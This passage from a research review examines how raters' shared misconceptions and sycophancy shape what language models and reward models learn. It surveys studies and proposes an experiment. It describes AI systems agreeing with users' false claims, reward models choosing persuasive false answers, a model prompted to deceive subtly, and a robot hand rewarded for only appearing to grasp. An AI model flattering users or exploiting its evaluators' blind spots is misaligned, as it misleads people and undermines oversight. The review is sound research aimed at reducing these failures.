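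The researchers also tested a remedy in which, after the usual training, they kept only the examples the student was most confident about and trained it again with a loss that penalizes confident disagreement with a label less severely. Average accuracy rose in 67 of 70 comparisons. When the supervisor had seen few exceptions, the selection tended to remove exceptions from the training set, and probably many wrong labels with them. Selecting questions by the raters' confidence could instead keep the wrong labels, as the previous section showed, because people are often confident about their misconceptions. The remedy depends on the student being less sure than its raters about the questions they get wrong.

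### Confident errors where the supervisor is unsure

A student can also make errors that its supervisor did not clearly teach it. In *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026) examined cases in which a student is confidently wrong about a pair of answers while its supervisor is undecided. They call this "blind-spot deception", but they measure confident error, not any intention to deceive.

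At their main threshold, a case counts if the student assigns the preferred answer less than a 25% chance of being better, while the supervisor assigns it between 25% and 75%. The researchers trained Llama models on two datasets of human preferences about helpful and harmless replies, so "wrong" means contrary to the human choice. For each dataset, they trained each of the two models by either imitation of preferred answers or reinforcement learning, and tried all four combinations.

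The share of student errors that met the definition ranged from 0.2% to 45.7%, with the highest figure on PKU-SafeRLHF when both the supervisor and the student were trained by reinforcement learning. The same combination gave 7.3% on HH-RLHF, where the highest figure was 16.2%, from a supervisor trained by imitation and a student trained by reinforcement learning. The supervisor's training method therefore seems to affect where its student goes wrong, but neither method was safer on both datasets.

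The spread of the student's confidence scores predicted these errors better than the other quantities Osooli and colleagues compared (a rank correlation of 0.93 across the eight settings). They propose it as a possible warning sign that needs no strong ceiling for comparison. Some of the correlation probably follows from the definitions, because a model whose scores all stay close to 50% can't be confidently wrong. The researchers describe the analysis as exploratory and did not test whether reducing the spread would prevent the errors.

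The measure could help a developer find questions on which the student settled on a wrong answer even though the labels gave it little guidance. It would miss the imaginary booking fee because it excludes every case in which the supervisor and the student are both confidently wrong.

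## Testing questions on which raters share a misconception

The experiments with artificial errors suggest that a model will copy its raters' mistakes if those mistakes follow a pattern it can predict. Popular misconceptions probably follow such a pattern, but a direct test requires raters who hold them. The closest early test is in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023). Sycophancy means seeking people's approval in unwanted ways, for example by agreeing with a user who is wrong.

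### Persuasive answers to 266 misconceptions

The researchers took about 75 misconceptions from TruthfulQA and about 50 from *Maintenance Phase*, a podcast that debunks health fads. GPT-4 generated the rest, and one of the researchers checked them with the help of web searches and GPT-4. In each test, a user states a misconception and asks for a comment. The researchers prepared three kinds of answer:

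- a brief correction without reasons, such as "I don't think that's right"
- a full correction, in which a model explains why the user is wrong
- an agreeing answer, in which a model argues for the misconception

The agreeing answers had an advantage. To produce each one, the researchers told a model to deceive people subtly, had it write 4,096 versions, and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. They don't describe selecting the full corrections this way.

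The researchers then scored the answers with the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2, its assistant at the time. Anthropic had trained this reward model on human judgments of helpfulness and AI judgments of harmlessness. It scored the agreeing answer above a brief correction 95% of the time. Detail may explain part of this result, since the agreeing answer was a persuasive paragraph and the correction was a single sentence. The reward model usually scored a full correction above the agreeing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the agreeing answer higher 45% of the time.

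People judged the more difficult comparison, between the agreeing answer and the full correction. Five crowd-workers judged each pair, giving 1,330 judgments. They were told not to consult other sources and asked only which answer was better. They tended to prefer the full correction, but less reliably on harder misconceptions. Sharma and colleagues conclude that feedback from non-experts may not be enough to eliminate sycophancy.

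In the last test, the Claude 2 reward model chose the answer it scored highest out of 4,096 from a model instructed to agree with the misconception. The researchers compared it with an ideal judge that always chooses a truthful answer if there is one. On the hardest misconceptions, the chosen answer was sycophantic about 75% of the time with the reward model and about 25% of the time with the ideal judge. So for about half of these misconceptions, the reward model chose a false answer when a truthful one was available.

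Even so, the answers this reward model selected were more truthful on average than the policy's unselected ones. They were somewhat more truthful still when the researchers began each conversation it scored with a request for strict factual accuracy. The reward model could evidently detect some falsehoods that it did not penalize by default.

### Whose misconceptions were they?

The study does not show which of these misconceptions the workers held. The researchers sorted the misconceptions into eight levels of difficulty by the probability that Claude 2 gave to each one being true. Claude 2 gave 76% of them a probability below 1%, and 84% a probability below 5%. If the levels are about equal in size, nearly all the misconceptions in the easiest six were ones to which Claude 2 gave less than a 1% chance of being true.

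The researchers treat this probability as an imperfect guide to what people believe, and the workers' results give some support for using it that way. But the hardest level mixes different kinds of claim. Many people may think waking a sleepwalker is dangerous, whereas few have any opinion on whether a probability density can exceed one. A worker who preferred the agreeing answer may have already held the false belief, or may have known nothing about the subject and found the argument convincing. Asking the workers about each claim beforehand would have shown which was the case.

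Some gold labels are also doubtful, as the researchers acknowledge. One supposed misconception is that the Earth is closest to the Sun during the summer, which is true in the southern hemisphere.

Finally, nobody trained a model on these 1,330 judgments. Claude 2's reward model had learned from other people's judgments of other conversations, so its 45% failure rate can't show whether it was more or less accurate than the raters who trained it.

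### Agreement in existing preference data

Sharma and colleagues also looked for sycophancy in the kind of data used to train reward models. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful and which agreed more with the user. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer people had preferred, though no single feature changed the probability that an answer was preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Other things being equal, people also favoured truthful answers.

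That analysis doesn't separate agreement with false claims from agreement with true ones, which is often a correct answer. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separates the two in three datasets. A language model identified the claims in each user's message, judged whether they were valid, and rated each response on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. Its judgments about inappropriate agreement matched people's in about 92% of 299 test cases.

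The agreement gap in the table is the share of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable response, minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one. The last column gives the corresponding gap for inappropriate agreement only.

| Dataset | Who judged | Agreement gap | Inappropriate agreement gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowd-workers acting as the user | +10.6 points | +2.3 points |
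| Chatbot Arena | Visitors judging answers to their own prompts | +8.6 points | +2.0 points |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 points | +0.1 points |

These averages are evidence against the idea that raters generally reward flattery, but the agreement gap varied widely across datasets and types of claim. When a user made an invalid claim about morals or relationships, the gap was +23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, +3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Among annotators in the United States, Community Alignment had a gap of +10.1 points on invalid factual claims, even though its overall gap was close to zero. That figure is very uncertain because it comes from 375 comparisons based on only about 125 separate choices.

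A dataset can also reward agreement with users even when it contains no mistakes. Suppose users' claims are true 80% of the time and raters always prefer the truthful answer. The answer that agrees with the user then wins 80% of the comparisons, so a reward model could fit most of the data by learning to favour agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility and recommend checking the balance of valid and invalid claims before training.

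Like the earlier study, their analysis doesn't measure what the raters believed. Chatbot Arena probably comes closest to the case of interest, since its visitors judge responses to their own claims and presumably believe many of them. The language model that judged validity could also have learned a popular misconception, and would then count agreement with it as appropriate.

### Training on answers that contain many errors

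No published study appears to have trained a model on the judgments of raters known to share a misconception and then scored the model separately on the questions those raters got wrong. Three studies cover parts of this experiment.

Canavan and colleagues cite one of them, *Critique Fine-Tuning* (Wang, Yue and Chen, 2025), as evidence that training on erroneous human supervision can make a model worse than it was before. Wang, Yue and Chen trained three models on 50,000 questions and answers, mostly in mathematics. The first two columns of results below show the decline. Each figure is an average over six mathematics benchmarks.

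| Model | Untrained | Trained on unchecked answers | Trained on answers GPT-4o judged correct | Trained on critiques of unchecked answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 20.3% | 16.1% | 21.8% | 27.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.4% | 20.2% | 38.2% | 48.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37.8% | 35.1% | 40.4% | 57.1% |

The unchecked answers are "human supervision" only in a loose sense. Language models extracted them from educational websites and rewrote them, so the models may have introduced some of the errors. The paper reports that over 50% of the answers are wrong, but also that GPT-4o judged about 56% of a set drawn from the same answers to be correct.

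Wrong answers also can't account for all of the damage. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 85.4% to 59.5% after training on unchecked answers, but it also fell to 70.8% after training on checked ones, so imitating the style of these answers was apparently harmful in itself.

The result in the last column is more encouraging. This model was trained to write critiques of the unchecked answers, using GPT-4o's critiques as examples. Flawed answers became useful once the training data included explanations of their flaws. A developer could do the same with raters' misconceptions only if the critic could identify them as wrong.

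Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, used real human errors. Workers had one to two minutes to write each of 1,000 example answers, and the researchers trained Llama 3 70B to imitate them. Workers also compared pairs of answers, taking a minute or less for each pair, and the researchers used these comparisons to improve the model in one of two ways. Training directly on the comparisons (direct preference optimization) helped at first but soon levelled off or improved the model only slowly. Using them to correct the example answers worked better. The model proposed a new answer to a question it had not trained on, a worker chose between the old answer and the new one, and the researchers trained a fresh copy of the model on the corrected set.

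One worker had explained "random forest", a machine learning method, as a forest that appears on no map. Another worker saw the model's correct explanation and chose it instead. Choosing between explanations can correct errors like this if people recognize the right answer. A worker who believes that broken mirrors bring bad luck would probably reject the correction. Ye and colleagues also measured success by GPT-4o's preferences rather than gold labels, and did not separately score the questions that workers had got wrong.

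*Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models* (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to make specific mistakes in mathematics, with the aim of simulating students, and measured accuracy separately on problems where the mistake applies and problems where it does not. Training the model only on the mistake lowered its accuracy on both. When the training data also included correct examples, the model learned the mistake while its overall accuracy at solving problems correctly stayed level or rose, in one case from 93% to 98%. Many of the mistakes took far fewer examples to learn than the 2,000 correct ones per problem type that the model needed to reach 90% accuracy.

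However, these mistakes were taught deliberately, with consistent examples of each. Real raters disagree with one another, and their misconceptions would make up a small part of a much more varied training set.

### The missing experiment

The following procedure would test the question directly. The numbers are only illustrative.

1. **Find the misconceptions.** Give 2,000 two-option questions to people from the same population as the raters, with 30 people answering each one from memory. Keep the questions on which at least 21 of the 30 choose the wrong answer. If people merely guess on 1,000 of the questions, about 21 of those will pass by luck, so repeat the test on the surviving questions with 30 new people. Have experts check the gold labels of those that pass twice.
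2. **Divide them at random.** Put 100 misconceptions in a training group and keep 100 others for testing. Keep closely related ones, such as two questions about mirrors, in the same group.
3. **Collect the raters' labels.** Show five new raters a true and a false answer to each training question, matched for length and wording, and use the majority's choice as the label. Ask separately which answer they think is true.
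4. **Train copies of one pretrained model** on the four sets of labels below, with several random seeds for each.
5. **Test every copy, and the untrained model,** on ordinary questions, on reworded versions of the 100 training misconceptions, and on the 100 new ones. Give the untrained model a few worked examples so that it knows how to respond.

| Training labels for 1,000 questions | Wrong labels |
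|---|---|
| Raters' labels for 900 ordinary questions and 100 misconceptions | 135 (45 ordinary, 90 misconceptions) |
| Raters' labels for 1,000 ordinary questions | 50 |
| Gold labels for the first set of questions, with errors added at random | 135 |
| Gold labels for the first set of questions | 0 |

The first and third sets contain the same questions and the same number of errors, so any difference between the resulting models must come from how the errors are distributed. The second set shows what a developer would gain by removing the misconceptions, and the fourth provides the strong ceiling. The procedure works for a reward model or a policy. Testing both would be best, since a policy can learn to exploit a reward model's rare mistakes.

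Confirming 200 misconceptions would be the hardest part. Sharma and colleagues' list is a possible starting point, but it includes claims that few people in most populations believe, such as that 5G caused the coronavirus.

Another option is to recruit raters by what they believe. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) recruited people with differing beliefs about COVID-19 to judge claims from a set of 121 that experts had already labeled using scientific articles. The study tested whether a debate between AI systems helped people judge the claims, but not what a model would learn from their judgments. In the experiment proposed here, people who hold a misconception and people who don't could compare the same answers to the same questions, and a separate model could be trained on each group's labels. The two groups might also differ in other ways, such as education or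 politics.

Researchers could rehearse the whole procedure cheaply by using models as raters. Carro and colleagues have published instructions that assign a model a false belief and, in one version, a demographic profile. This would help researchers choose sample sizes, but it couldn't replace human raters, whose beliefs may affect their judgments differently.

### What each hypothesis predicts

Suppose the untrained model answers 60% of the misconception questions correctly and the model trained on gold labels answers 85%. The table gives invented accuracies on these questions for the other three models, under five hypotheses about what training on raters' labels does.

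| Hypothesis | Trained with misconceptions: same ones | Trained with misconceptions: new ones | Trained without them: new ones | Trained with random errors: new ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only show the model which task is wanted | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| All wrong labels do similar damage | 70% | 70% | 80% | 70% |
| The model learns particular wrong answers | 25% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Wrong labels teach the model to predict its raters | 20% | 30% | 80% | 80% |
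| The model predicts its raters even if their labels are right | 20% | 30% | 35% | 75% |

Under the third hypothesis, a developer could repair the damage by finding and correcting the affected questions. The fourth is worse, because the model would repeat misconceptions that never appeared in its training labels. Its accuracy would fall well below the untrained model's 60%, so training would have suppressed correct answers the model used to give.

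Under the fifth hypothesis, the model becomes the human simulator described earlier, so removing the misconceptions from the training set doesn't help. Random errors do much less harm here because they leave most labels on misconception questions correct, and those labels contradict the rule "say what raters would say". The remedy would be to add correct labels for at least some misconceptions.

An overall average would largely hide these differences, as in the earlier 1,000-question example.

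With 100 new misconceptions, it would be easy to distinguish 80% from 30% but hard to distinguish 80% from 70%, because the standard error of the difference between 80% and 70% is about 6 points if the two models' errors are unrelated. Testing the first two hypotheses would therefore require a larger test, or models that fail on many of the same questions, which makes a paired comparison more precise.

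It would also help to divide the results by whether the model answered each question correctly before training. If a correct answer changes to the raters' wrong one, that is evidence that the labels overrode something the model had learned. If the answer was wrong both before and after training, the model may never have learned the correct one.

### Modelling what raters believe

If raters' false beliefs do mislead the model, one remedy is to take those beliefs into account when interpreting the raters' judgments. Lang and Forré (2025) develop this idea mathematically in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*. They start from an earlier experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand and rewarded it for grasping a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, so the reward reinforced the wrong behaviour. If the developers had known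 that a person believed the hand was holding the ball, they could have credited the reward to grasping instead.

Lang and Forré assume that people judge behaviour by adding up its features, such as whether the ball was grasped, with each feature weighted by how much they value it. A person's judgment depends on the features they believe are present, while the quality of the behaviour depends on the features that really are present:

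judgment = sum of (believed strength of each feature × its value)

true quality = sum of (actual strength of each feature × its value)

A learner that knows the beliefs can work out the values from the first equation and use them in the second. Suppose a rater values truth at 3 points and warmth at 1, and scores two answers about the broken mirror:

| Answer | Rater thinks it is true | Warm | Rater's score | Actually true | Corrected score |
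|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Seven years of bad luck, I'm afraid. Poor you!" | Yes | Yes | 4 | No | 1 |
| "Nothing, apart from the broken glass." | No | No | 0 | Yes | 3 |

The correction reverses the ranking, but these two scores aren't enough to justify it. A rater who values warmth at 4 points and truth at 0 would give the same scores, and for that rater the first answer is better. If the rater also gives 3 points to a cold answer that they believe is true, truth must be worth 3 points and warmth 1. Lang and Forré prove more generally that the ambiguity disappears when the beliefs behind the judgments cover every combination of features that can occur.

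The paper also shows that an exact model of a person's beliefs is unnecessary, which matters because nobody can list all the features that a person uses. A more flexible model is enough if it can represent every set of values and judgments that the exact one allows, and if the judgments still leave no ambiguity. Lang and Forré propose building such a model from the internal representations of a large pretrained model, but they have not tested this.

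With this approach, a language model's detailed knowledge of what people believe would help correct their judgments instead of leading the model to imitate them. The approach could remove the need for raters to know the facts, as long as their judgments show that they value truth. But it still requires a source for the true answer. In the robot example, the simulator records where the hand is. For factual questions, the answer has to come from gold labels or from the model's own knowledge, which is hard to check on questions without gold labels.

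### Telling the model how reliable each judgment is

Harris and colleagues propose a simpler remedy, Evaluation-Conditioned Training. During training, each prompt describes whoever is judging the answer and how reliable they are. After training, the prompt describes an ideal judge, in the hope that the model will answer as such a judge would want, even though no ideal judge rated its answers in training.

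They tested this on one-digit addition with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A user proposes an answer to a sum, and the model has to say whether it is correct. The reward depends on the judge's suggestibility, *s*:

| | Model accepts the answer | Model rejects the answer |
|---|---|---|
| User's answer is right | 1 or *s*, whichever is larger | 0 |
| User's answer is wrong | *s* | 1 |

When *s* is above 1, accepting a wrong answer earns more than rejecting it. During training, *s* varied between 0.5 and 1.5. If the values were evenly spread, their average was 1, so a model that wasn't given *s* would earn the same on average whether it accepted or rejected a wrong answer. A model that was given *s* could earn more by being truthful with strict judges and agreeable with suggestible ones. For the test, the researchers set the stated suggestibility to 0%, lower than any value used in training.

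| Training | False-positive rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 52.6% |
| No description of the judge | 47.9% ± 2.3 | 51.5% ± 2.8 |
| Descriptions assigned at random | 47.6% ± 5.0 | 48.4% ± 5.6 |
| Correct descriptions | 21.6% ± 15.8 | 73.8% ± 19.3 |

The figures after ± are standard deviations across nine runs that differed only in their random seed. The model learned to respond to the description in six of the nine runs. If accuracy in the other three stayed close to the untrained model's, the six successful runs averaged about 84%. The overall mean of 73.8% therefore describes neither group well. A developer would need some gold labels to tell whether a run had succeeded, but a few should be enough because the difference is so large.

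The control with random descriptions rules out the possibility that extra text in the prompt alone explains the improvement. But the researchers had set *s* themselves, so they could describe each judge's reliability exactly. The model could also very likely already produce the correct answers and only had to stop deferring to the user.

Their other experiment shows why the untrained baseline matters. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on politically slanted answers, with or without labels for the slant, and then asked it for unbiased answers. The share of even-handed responses was 49.8% after training without labels and 64.8% after training with them. The untrained model scored 82.0% with the same request, although it also refused more often. Training on slanted answers therefore made the model less even-handed, even when the slant was labeled.

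To use the method against misconceptions, a developer would have to estimate how reliable raters are on each topic without gold labels for most of the questions. A pilot like the one described above could provide the estimates. A label might give the accuracy of people like the rater on each topic, such as 20% on superstitions and 90% on geography. A coarser label could give the working conditions, such as whether the rater answered from memory or spent an hour with reference books.

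The proposed experiment could test this by adding two more models, both trained on the raters' labels, including the misconceptions. One would get correct reliability estimates, and the other would get the same estimates shuffled. When both are asked to answer as a perfectly reliable judge would, the first should do much better than the second on new misconceptions. To be worth using, it should also do better than the untrained model.
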